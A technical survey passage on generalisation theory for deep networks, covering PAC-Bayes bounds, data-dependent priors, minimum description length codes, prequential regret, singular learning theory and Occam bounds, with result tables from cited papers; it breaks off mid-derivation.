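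If a network has a million weights and its total KL is 5,000 nats, the average is 0.005 nats per weight. Shifting a weight's mean by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, while keeping its distribution as wide as the prior, already adds that much. A useful bound for such a network therefore requires most weights to stay close to the prior and to tolerate almost as much noise as the prior contains.

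This is possible if training ends in a flat minimum, a region where large changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. A wide posterior centred there still has a low training error. In a sharp minimum, the posterior must be narrow to keep the training error low, which raises the KL. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, started from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only when they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good solutions.

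*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raises an objection to simpler measures of flatness, such as the curvature of the training loss. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the minimum look much sharper. Curvature alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

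KL avoids the problem because it measures the width of Q relative to P. If we rescale a weight in both distributions, every ratio in the formula stays the same, so the KL does too. If we rescale the weight only in Q, the KL changes, but the theorem holds for both versions of Q. Since both make the same predictions, we can use the smaller bound. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that the true bounds for their networks may be much smaller than the ones they computed, because large networks have many such symmetries.

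### From two hidden units to millions of weights

John Langford and Rich Caruana first computed bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2001. According to Dziugaite and Roy, the networks had two hidden units and were trained on several hundred examples. For each weight, Langford and Caruana searched for the largest change that kept the training error within about 1% of its original value, and they used these tolerances to set the widths of the posterior. The resulting bounds were non-vacuous, but the method does not scale. In a large network, changing a single weight often has a negligible effect, so the tolerances are a poor guide to how much noise can be added to all the weights at once.

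Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent on the bound instead. They trained fully connected networks with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimise an upper limit on the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights and chose its variance from a grid, which loosened the bound slightly. The final bounds use the kl form and hold with probability 96.5%.

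| Hidden layers | Weights | SGD test error | Randomised test error | Bound | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 5,144 |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 7,861 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% | 8,558 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous | 201,131 |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They are still loose, since testing on held-out images gives a bound of around 3%. But the network with five times as many weights had a bound only 6 percentage points higher, while the best available upper limit on its VC dimension was seven times as large.

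The random-label control shows that the method's result depends on the data, as any explanation of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues must. With the same architecture, the KL was about 40 times as large for random labels as for true labels. On the random labels, the optimiser stopped at a training error of 11%, with a KL large enough to make the bound vacuous. A posterior equal to the prior would have given a better bound, only slightly above 50%, because its KL is zero and its error is about 50%.

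Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained randomised networks by minimising PAC-Bayes bounds from the start. One of their training objectives comes from a bound that is tighter than McAllester's when the error is below 25%. On MNIST with all ten digits, using a prior centred on random weights, a four-layer convolutional network reached a test error of 5.1% and a bound of 21.7%. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave a test error of 0.9%. The KL penalty kept the weights close to their random starting values. Weakening the penalty during training lowered the test error to 3.1% but raised the bound to 28.2%.

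### Training the prior on part of the data

A prior centred on random weights makes the bound pay for everything the network learns. The standard theorem does not allow the prior to depend on the data used in the bound, but, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains, one can split the training set. One part trains the prior, and the other part, with m examples, enters the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting formula:

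kl(L̂₂(Q)||L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P₁) + ln(2√m/δ))/m.

Here P₁ is the prior trained on the first part and L̂₂ is the error on the second. The posterior can still use all n examples. Dividing by m instead of n makes each nat of KL add more to the bound, but a trained prior can lower the KL by much more than enough to compensate.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, tested the approach on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units. With a prior centred on random weights, the test error was 11.6% and the bound was 30.3%. With a prior trained on 70% of the data, the test error fell to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet had a test error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training gave a test error of about 16%.

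An earlier preprint by some of the Pérez-Ortiz team reported a bound of 2.3% for this MNIST architecture with a randomly centred prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce that figure, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reported 31.6% for the same kind of prior.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the bound for their convolutional MNIST network from 21.7% to 1.55% by training the prior on half the data. The network's test error was 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights and a prior trained on 70% of the data reached a bound of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

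*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) avoids splitting the training set. It proves that the prior's mean can depend on the whole set if the algorithm that chooses it is differentially private, though this makes the bound looser. Its tightest bound on MNIST was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%.

### The comparison with a held-out test

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) object in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* that these small bounds explain very little. The KL term measures only the change from the prior to the posterior. If the prior has already learned the task, the KL is close to zero and the bound becomes an ordinary test bound for the prior on held-out examples. They computed such a test bound and found that it was at least as tight as earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds.

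The MNIST result above fits this description. The network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the posterior's, and the KL was only about 0.0001 nats per example. The PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55%, close to the bound of about 1.5% that a standard test bound would give, with 97.5% confidence, for a network that misclassified 1.3% of 30,000 fresh images.

On CIFAR-10 the posterior sometimes learned more than the prior, but the bound then became looser. The table gives the results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for a nine-layer network with a prior trained on half the data. The prior's test error was 25.2%.

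| Training objective | KL per example (nats) | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester's bound | 0.0035 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Bound tighter below 25% error | 0.0089 | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Bound with an adjustable trade-off | 0.0611 | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| Training loss plus a scaled-down KL | 1.5107 | 22.0% | 86.3% |

The tightest bound belongs to the posterior that improved least on the prior. In fact, its test error was slightly worse.

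Dziugaite and colleagues reply that a held-out test shows only that a network generalises. A bound with a trained prior can also show something about the learning process, because it is small only if the early data largely determine the final weights. They found that the prior predicted the final weights fairly well once its training run and the full run started with the same part of the data. They also constructed a linear problem with 100 training examples in which the earliest examples influence the weights most. In this problem, even a prior chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution to minimise the expected KL gives a vacuous bound (in a version of the theorem that is linear in KL). A prior based on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%.

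Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues offer a more practical defence. Their procedure trains the final network on all the data and can still certify it without setting examples aside. This is an advantage when labels are scarce, but in their experiments the second half of the data added little.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, worked out how good a prior has to be. They illustrate their result with a bound due to Olivier Catoni:

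L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ[KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)] + 1/(8nλ),

where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. The best posterior is that of the Gibbs algorithm, proportional to P(w)e^(−L̂(w)/λ). With this posterior, the terms L̂(Q) + λKL(Q||P) equal −λ ln E_P[e^(−L̂(w)/λ)]. This depends only on how the training error is distributed when one draws networks from the prior. Nothing else about the architecture or the data matters. A small bound therefore requires the prior to give enough probability to networks with a low training error.

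PAC-Bayes can certify that a trained posterior improves on the average network in the prior, as long as good classifiers are not too rare under the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a prior split equally between two classifiers, with 500 training examples. One classifier makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. The prior's average error is 25%, but with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the bound for the best posterior is 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on one classifier with a 10% error gives a worse bound, 15.5%. For some simple tasks, such as learning a threshold on a line, no prior gives good classifiers enough weight under every data distribution.

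### The probability that random weights fit the data

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis turned this requirement into the complexity measure itself in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020). Suppose we initialise a network at random, over and over, and keep only the networks that happen to classify the entire training set correctly. Let P(fit) be the fraction we keep. If Q is the distribution of the networks we keep, its density is 1/P(fit) times that of the prior, so KL(Q||P) = ln[1/P(fit)]. The training error is zero, and the kl form becomes

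−ln(1 − L(Q)) ≤ (ln[1/P(fit)] + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Bayesian statisticians call P(fit) the marginal likelihood. It depends on the functions that networks compute. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and a Gaussian posterior around one of them gives a larger bound because it distinguishes that setting from the others. P(fit) adds up the probability of all of them.

P(fit) is always tiny, but the bound depends on how tiny. With 50,000 images and P(fit) = e^(−5,000), the bound is 9.5%. For random labels with two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label the same n images. The probabilities of these labellings add up to 1, so a random labelling has an average probability of 2^(−n), or about e^(−34,657) for 50,000 images. This gives a bound of 50%, the same as chance.

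No one can estimate such probabilities by drawing random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate a very wide random network by a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which one can estimate the probability mathematically. *Position* (2025), a critique of fragile generalisation measures, reports that the marginal-likelihood bound is tight and correctly ranks three two-class datasets by difficulty.

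This explanation attributes generalisation to the architecture and random initialisation, which together make some functions far more likely than others before training begins. The bound does not involve SGD, so applying it to ordinary training requires assuming that SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the training data.

### Bounds for ordinary networks

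These bounds all apply to L(Q), the average error of networks drawn from Q, not to the error of any single network. A majority vote over Q is deterministic, and whenever it is wrong, at least half of the networks, weighted by Q, are wrong too. Its error is therefore at most 2L(Q), so a 16% bound on L(Q) gives a 32% bound for the vote. That bound still does not cover the network that SGD produced.

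One can also try to show that the noise in Q is too small to change the fixed network's predictions. This requires a narrow posterior, which makes the KL divergence large, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that most attempts yield vacuous bounds at this step. If the prior covers only networks that can be encoded in finitely many bits, Q can put all its probability on one of them, as in bounds for quantised or pruned models.

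*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the test error without using PAC-Bayes. The method divides the data space into 200 regions, chosen without the training set, and adds to the training error an uncertainty term that depends on how many training examples fall into each region. Than and Phan applied the bound to 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights. With regions based on the ImageNet validation images, the bounds were between about 30% and 46%, while the test errors were between 12% and 30%.

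This theorem cannot hold as stated. With randomly chosen regions, the bound for each of the 30 networks is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points, because the uncertainty term does not depend on the network. The theorem is supposed to hold however the network depends on the training set. Yet the ImageNet network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a training error of 4.8% and a test error of 99.9%, while the same formula would limit its population error to about 41%. A lookup table that memorises the training set and answers wrongly everywhere else would violate the bound every time. The proof probably goes wrong where it treats the trained network as fixed while averaging over training sets. That calculation would be valid for a network that did not depend on the examples, but the networks whose generalisation needs explaining are trained on them.

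In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the error of an unmodified network by comparing it with a surrogate, a second model whose error is easier to bound. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either the surrogate makes one too or the two models disagree. The original's population error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Estimating that rate requires new images but no labels.

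The surrogate can be a randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound. On MNIST, this gave a bound of 4.83% for a network with a test error of 0.50%. On CIFAR-10, it gave a bound of 28.13% for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84%. The surrogate's own PAC-Bayes guarantee of 14.04% made up about half of the CIFAR-10 bound, and disagreement made up the rest. Than and Phan's formula gave bounds of 87% and 91% on the same datasets, close to the 90% error of random guessing.

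Bazinet and colleagues also tried surrogates based on compressed models and on small subsets of the training data. The tightest bounds, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, came from training the surrogate on a random subset and testing it on the remaining labelled examples. The PAC-Bayes surrogates did most of their learning during pretraining, before the bound applied. Pretraining used 20% of the MNIST training data and 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 data, and the average KL was only 4.7 nats for MNIST and 1.6 nats for CIFAR-10.

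## Minimum description length and the codes used for networks

The minimum description length (MDL) principle counts every bit needed to reproduce the data, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training moves a distribution over weights. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, and Peter Grünwald set it out in a 2007 textbook. The best model under MDL is the one that gives the shortest total code for the model and the data together. A more complex model may shorten the code for the data, but it is worth using only if this saves more bits than the extra complexity adds.

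Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the class labels. The uniform code involves no learning and gives every class the same probability. It takes 166,000 bits to send the CIFAR-10 labels, the same as for random ones, and 199,000 bits for the 60,000 MNIST labels. If both sides had the same trained network, they could use its predictions to encode the labels. A label predicted with probability 0.99 would then take 0.014 bits, and one predicted with probability 0.01 would take 6.6 bits. The average code length per label is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are usually trained to minimise. However, the receiver does not have the trained network, and the codes below differ in how they make up for this.

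### The two-part code

The sender can transmit the weights w first and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions. The total length is

L(w) − Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* illustrates the idea with nine possible models of a coin. Naming one of them costs log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, however long the sequence of tosses is. If the coin lands heads 100 times in a row, the model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 encodes the tosses in 15.2 bits. The total is 18.4 bits, against 100 bits without a model.

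Networks take far more bits to describe. Even the small Inception network's 32-bit weights take over 300 times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels. Storing each weight with fewer digits shortens the description but can make the predictions worse.

### The variational code and bits-back

If many nearby values of a weight work equally well, the two-part code wastes bits on specifying one of them exactly. The variational code recovers these bits. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the method to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp in 1993.

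Suppose a network has a single weight, and the prior P gives equal probability to 1,024 values. Training produces a posterior Q that gives equal probability to 64 of these values, all of which predict the labels about equally well. The sender also has an unrelated message to transmit.

1. The sender uses the next 6 bits of the unrelated message to choose one of the 64 values.
2. The sender transmits that value with the code for P, which takes 10 bits, and then transmits the labels using the network's predictions.
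3. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats the training and obtains the same Q.
4. The receiver sees which of the 64 values the sender chose, and so recovers 6 bits of the unrelated message.

The weight has therefore cost only 10 − 6 = 4 bits, which is KL(Q||P). In general, the length of the variational code is

KL(Q||P) + E_Q[−Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The first term is the same divergence as in PAC-Bayes. Hinton and van Camp used this idea as a training method in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the noise during training to balance prediction error against the information in the weights. They argued that networks generalise well when the weights contain much less information than the training outputs.

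### The prequential code

The prequential code never transmits the weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, training procedure and random seed. The sender encodes the first few labels with the uniform code. Both sides train on these labels, and the sender uses the resulting network to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the process until the receiver has every label. The receiver can then train the final network too.

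The predictor in the following example ignores the images, which keeps the arithmetic short. If c of the first t labels are "cat", it gives "cat" a probability of (c + 1)/(t + 2) for the next label.

| Image | Label | Probability given to this label | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Cat | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Cat | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | Dog | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| 5 | Cat | 4/6 | 0.58 |
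| 6 | Cat | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | Cat | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 8 | Cat | 7/9 | 0.36 |

The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 bits for the uniform code. After all eight labels, the predictor gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. If the receiver had known this predictor from the start, the labels would have taken 4.58 bits. The other 1.59 bits are needed because the receiver has to learn the predictor from the labels.

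### Code lengths for real networks

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared these codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits. For the three two-part codes, they used other groups' networks and counted only the weights, so the true totals are higher.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
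|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | Over 8,600 | 98.4% | Over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | Over 400 | 98.4% | Over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, weights in a small random subspace | Over 9.3 | 90% | Over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2–24.1 | 95.5–98.2% | 89.0 | 61.6–66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

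(The ranges for the variational code reflect inconsistent figures in the paper.)

The prequential code needed only 0.9 bits per CIFAR-10 label, so a network with millions of weights can still compress its training labels. The prequential code was about half as long as the variational code on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimises a code length and ordinary training does not. Theory also predicts that, for simpler statistical models, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes have almost the same length given enough data.

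Blier and Ollivier suggest several possible reasons. The length of the variational code equals that of an ideal Bayesian code plus the KL divergence of Q from the true Bayesian posterior. The optimiser may not have found the best Q, and even the best Q may be a poor approximation because it treats the weights as independent Gaussians. The Bayesian code may also be longer than the prequential code. They doubt that the prior is the main cause, because several priors gave similar results. They left the question open, but the low accuracy is consistent with the PAC-Bayes experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where a KL penalty also kept networks from learning as much as in ordinary training.

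The variational code distinguishes true labels from random ones. On MNIST with true labels, about half of the code's length described the weights. With random labels, its length approached that of the uniform code and the information in the weights fell to zero, because memorising the labels would not have shortened the code.

The prequential code can be inefficient early in training, because a large network trained on a few images can make confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't catch up with the uniform code's until 5,000. Switching reduces the problem by encoding each block with whichever model does best on it, including the uniform one. The sender must also specify which model to use, but this adds very few bits.

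A prequential code is short when the network trained on each part of the data predicts the next part well. This is what generalisation means, so a short code does not by itself explain generalisation. Blier and Ollivier's result shows that good generalisation at every dataset size implies good compression, but not why the networks generalise.

### Cheaper prequential training

Blier and Ollivier retrained their networks for every block, which takes a lot of computation. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, train one network continuously on a mixture of new and old examples. To avoid holding the whole dataset in memory, they read old examples from disk through several "replay streams". Each stream moves through the data in order and sometimes jumps back to the beginning, which approximates random sampling. After encoding each new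 batch, they use it to adjust the network's confidence before training on it.

Their best code took 31,900 bits on CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 on MNIST. On ImageNet it took 2.8 million bits, against 4.8 million in earlier work and about 12.8 million for the uniform code. The CIFAR-10 code is much shorter than Blier and Ollivier's basic prequential code, but only slightly shorter than their switching code. Most of the improvement came from better network training rather than the new way of coding. Without the added techniques, continuous training gave a code of about 46,700 bits, and standardising the weights in the convolutional layers reduced this to 38,100. The best CIFAR-10 run used about a quarter less computation than the best conventional training run.

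Bornschein and colleagues also show that networks with similar final accuracy can have different code lengths. They made colour images by putting a different MNIST digit in each of the red, green and blue channels, and labelled each image with its red digit. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three channels did about equally well on held-out images. The code length for the network that saw only red was about 300 nats shorter, because the other networks needed more examples to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits.

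### Prequential regret and excess description length

The 1.59 bits in the cat example are the prequential regret, the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final model. Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. It is larger when a network learns slowly and smaller when it predicts well after a few examples. The code does not say which bits describe the weights, since every bit it sends encodes a label. (Requential coding, a newer scheme, gives an explicit code for the trained model.)

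Regret distinguishes a network that has memorised random labels from one trained on true labels. No code can beat the uniform code on average for random labels, so a network that memorises 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels with almost no remaining loss has an expected regret of at least about 166,000 bits. For true labels, regret cannot exceed the length of the prequential code, which was 45,300 bits in Blier and Ollivier's experiment.

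Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on test data instead. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = prequential code length − n × test loss.

Suppose 80% of all images in the cat example show cats. The final predictor then has an expected loss of 0.722 bits per new label, or 5.78 bits for eight labels, so the EDL is 0.39 bits. Regret is larger by 1.20 bits because the predictor does better on the eight labels it has seen. In general,

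regret = EDL + n × (test loss − training loss).

Regret therefore includes the generalisation gap in log-loss as one of its terms, so by construction it tends to correlate with the gap across networks.

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to study whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task, brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. A few examples may be enough to bring out an existing ability. But if a task requires 100 separate facts, and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all. In their toy model, the EDL gained per example rises as the model approaches full coverage and then falls.

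Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is non-negative if no training step raises the expected population loss. They also argue that EDL is close to zero for random labels, however much the network is trained. This holds if the network stays uncertain about new images, but a network that memorises may become confidently wrong about them. With ten classes, a network that gives 99% probability to an arbitrary class has a test loss of about 8.8 bits per image on random labels. If its predictions were uniform during the first pass through 50,000 images and became this confident in later passes, the EDL would be about −276,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that training has damaged generalisation.

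Another of their examples concerns how much can be learned from a single label. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them assigns the label "yes" to a certain image. If the label is "yes", encoding it takes 10 bits, and it identifies the rule. Donoway and colleagues put the limit for a two-class label at 1 bit of EDL, but this limit holds only on average over the possible labels.

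### Does regret bound the information in the weights?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to turn the interpretation of regret into a theorem. In this subsection and the next, X and Y stand for all the training images and all their labels, and W for the final weights. Three probabilities matter:

- p_W(Y|X) is the probability that the final network gives to the training labels.
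- P_preq(Y|X) is the probability that the prequential code gives to them.
- T(Y|X,W) is the probability that the labels were Y, given that training on X produced the weights W.

The theorem assumes that p_W(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X,W). It then follows that

E[regret] ≥ I(W;Y|X) + E[KL(P(Y|X)||P_preq(Y|X))],

where P(Y|X) is the true distribution of the labels. The mutual information I(W;Y|X) measures how much the weights reveal about the labels to someone who already has the images. It is the expected length of a bits-back code for the weights, if the prior is the distribution of weights that training on these images would produce with labels drawn afresh.

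The proof starts with the regret, which equals log[p_W(Y|X)/P_preq(Y|X)]. By the assumption, replacing p_W(Y|X) with T(Y|X,W) cannot increase the regret. The resulting expression is the sum of log[T(Y|X,W)/P(Y|X)], whose average is the mutual information, and log[P(Y|X)/P_preq(Y|X)], whose average is the KL divergence.

The assumption is much stronger than it looks. If training uses a fixed random seed, changing even one label usually changes the weights, so the weights identify the labels and T(Y|X,W) = 1. The assumption then requires the network to give all the training labels a probability of exactly 1, which means zero training loss. Most classifiers use a softmax output, which gives every class a positive probability, so their loss can approach zero but not reach it. Yang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when the weights almost identify the labels. They expect many different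 sets of labels to lead to the same weights in typical training, but that is unlikely for networks with millions of weights stored at high precision.

A slightly weaker result needs no such assumption. Any code for the labels uses at least H(Y|X) bits on average, and I(W;Y|X) cannot exceed H(Y|X). The expected prequential code length is therefore always at least I(W;Y|X). Subtracting the expected code length under the final model gives

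E[regret] ≥ I(W;Y|X) − E[−log p_W(Y|X)].

For a network with almost no training loss, the theorem's bound on I(W;Y|X) thus remains nearly correct.

The same argument reveals a more serious limitation, which is that the theorem concerns the information that the weights contain about noise in the labels, while regret on clean data mainly measures how quickly the network learns. H(Y|X) is the label noise, or the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the images are known, and I(W;Y|X) cannot exceed it. If the images fully determine the labels, both quantities are zero, no matter how complicated the network is. If 1% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, the noise would be about 5,600 bits. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, so most of its length would come from learning to predict the labels.

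### The resulting guarantee is vacuous

Yang and colleagues then use regret to bound the test error. They start with a pool of examples and split it at random into n training examples and m test examples. For randomised training, their bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error||pooled error) ≤ (1/n)[ln C(n+m,n) + 2E[regret]/δ + ln(2ξ/δ)].

The pooled error is the error on the training and test examples together, C(n+m,n) is the number of possible training-test splits, and ξ is a constant, depending only on n and m, from an earlier PAC-Bayes theorem. Regret is in nats here. The number of splits appears because the code for the weights depends on which images were in the training set, so a complete description must also identify the split.

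If the training and test sets are the same size, identifying the split takes about 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, per training example. With zero training error, this term alone gives a bound of 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75 on the pooled error. But the pooled error cannot exceed 0.5, because the network classifies the training half of the pool correctly. The bound would therefore be vacuous even if regret were zero.

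Changing the sizes of the training and test sets does not help, because C(n+m,n) is always at least ((n+m)/n)ⁿ. With zero training error, the bound on the pooled error is therefore never below m/(n+m), which is the pooled error of a network that gets every test example wrong.

The corresponding theorem for training with a fixed seed has the same problem at every level of training error. It excludes only outcomes whose probability under a random split is below a given threshold. That threshold is below 1/C(n+m,n), the probability of any one split, so the theorem cannot exclude a split in which every test prediction is wrong.

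The regret term alone would also be too large. If the CIFAR-10 network above had almost no training loss, its regret would be about 0.63 nats per example. At 95% confidence, the factor 2/δ is 40, which raises the term to about 25 nats per example. Regret may still be a useful empirical measure, but these theorems provide no useful guarantee based on it.

### Counting parameters in singular models

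Classical MDL theory gives a simple estimate of the number of bits needed to describe a model. With n examples, sampling error usually makes it pointless to specify a parameter more precisely than about 1/√n. Specifying a parameter to that precision takes ½ log₂ n bits, so a model with k parameters takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits. For a network with 1.2 million weights and 50,000 examples, that is about 9.4 million bits, far more than the uniform code uses for the CIFAR-10 labels.

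This estimate assumes that different parameters give different predictions and that any small change in them makes the fit worse. Networks violate both assumptions. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to study models with this kind of redundancy.

Singular learning theory uses the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the classical case, this volume shrinks as ε^(k/2) as ε goes to zero, where k is the number of weights. In a singular model it shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ, the learning coefficient, can be much smaller than k/2. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its excess loss is a². The loss does not depend on b, so λ is ½, whereas k/2 is 1.

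Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this theory to description length. They construct a two-part code that gives shorter descriptions to functions that occupy a larger volume of weight space, and compare its length with that of a code based on the true distribution. The excess is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is now the multiplicity, a whole number that describes the shape of the low-loss region. Thus λ replaces k/2 in the main term. The proof assumes independent examples, a finite set of possible outcomes and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. It also requires every outcome to have a probability above some fixed minimum. In Bayesian learning, λ/n is also the main term in the expected generalisation error, so the same number governs both compression and generalisation.

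Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. They stored the weights of each training checkpoint at lower and lower precision until the loss rose by 0.5, and compared the precision needed with an estimate of λ obtained by adding noise to those weights. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more precision, and linear fits over a large range of checkpoints had an R² of 0.98. This supports the link, but the fits exclude some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, which would produce some correlation anyway. The true λ of a large language model is also unknown, and the estimates depend on the sampling settings.

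### Simplicity bias as compression

Neural networks often learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose that networks behave like a learner that minimises the length of a two-part code. Describing a pattern takes a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits added by poor predictions grows with the number of training examples.

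Suppose a colour cue takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a digit's shape takes 2,100 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per label. Shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits on each label, so a learner that minimises the total number of bits should switch from colour to shape at 5,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested such predictions by training networks to tell whether the digit in a coloured MNIST image was smaller or greater than 5. The label depended on the digit's shape, but colour or a small watermark could also help predict it. They estimated the description length of each feature by shuffling the others and measuring the excess prequential code length of a network trained on the shuffled data. They then trained networks on different amounts of the original data, and found which feature each network relied on by shuffling one feature at a time.

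Networks switched from colour to shape as the dataset grew, and switched earlier when colour was a less reliable cue. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In another set of experiments, the watermark predicted the label better than shape but was harder to learn. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark when they had more data. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch. The watermark would not help on images from elsewhere, so more training data could make the network less reliable on them.

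These results also bear on Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity depends on the choice of code. Here the network's own training procedure defines the code, and a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples. This makes the theory testable, and the experiments show that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when several are available. However, the theory does not explain why the network learns some features faster than others. It also treats features as separate and predicts abrupt switches, while real networks combined them and changed gradually.

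## Generalisation guarantees from compressed models, up to large language models

A short code for the trained model gives a more direct guarantee than a short code for the labels. If a network has a short description under a code chosen before training, its error on new data is unlikely to be much higher than its training error. Researchers first applied this result to image classifiers and then, from 2023, to large language models. In nearly every case the guarantee covers a compressed version of the network, and it is less clear how much this explains about the original.

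### The code-length bound

If a model h is chosen without looking at the training set, its training loss is an average of n independent losses. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the generalisation gap exceeds t with probability at most e^(−2nt²).

Training does look at the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might produce. The proof has three steps.

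1. *Divide up the risk.* Choose a prefix code for models, and let L(h) be the length of h's codeword in bits. Allow the inequality for h to fail with probability δ·2^(−L(h)), so that models with short codewords get a larger share of the total risk δ.
2. *Add up the shares.* By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−L(h)) sum to at most 1. The probability that the inequality fails for at least one model is at most the sum of the shares (the union bound), and therefore at most δ.
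3. *Solve for the gap.* Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−L(h)) and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code then satisfies

gap ≤ √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

This is called an Occam bound because it favours simple descriptions. It is closely related to PAC-Bayes. If the prior gives h probability 2^(−L(h)) and the posterior puts all its probability on h, the KL divergence is L(h) ln 2. The guarantee then covers a single deterministic network.

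A sharper version applies to models with no training errors. A model with population error p classifies all n training examples correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Using this in place of Hoeffding's limit gives

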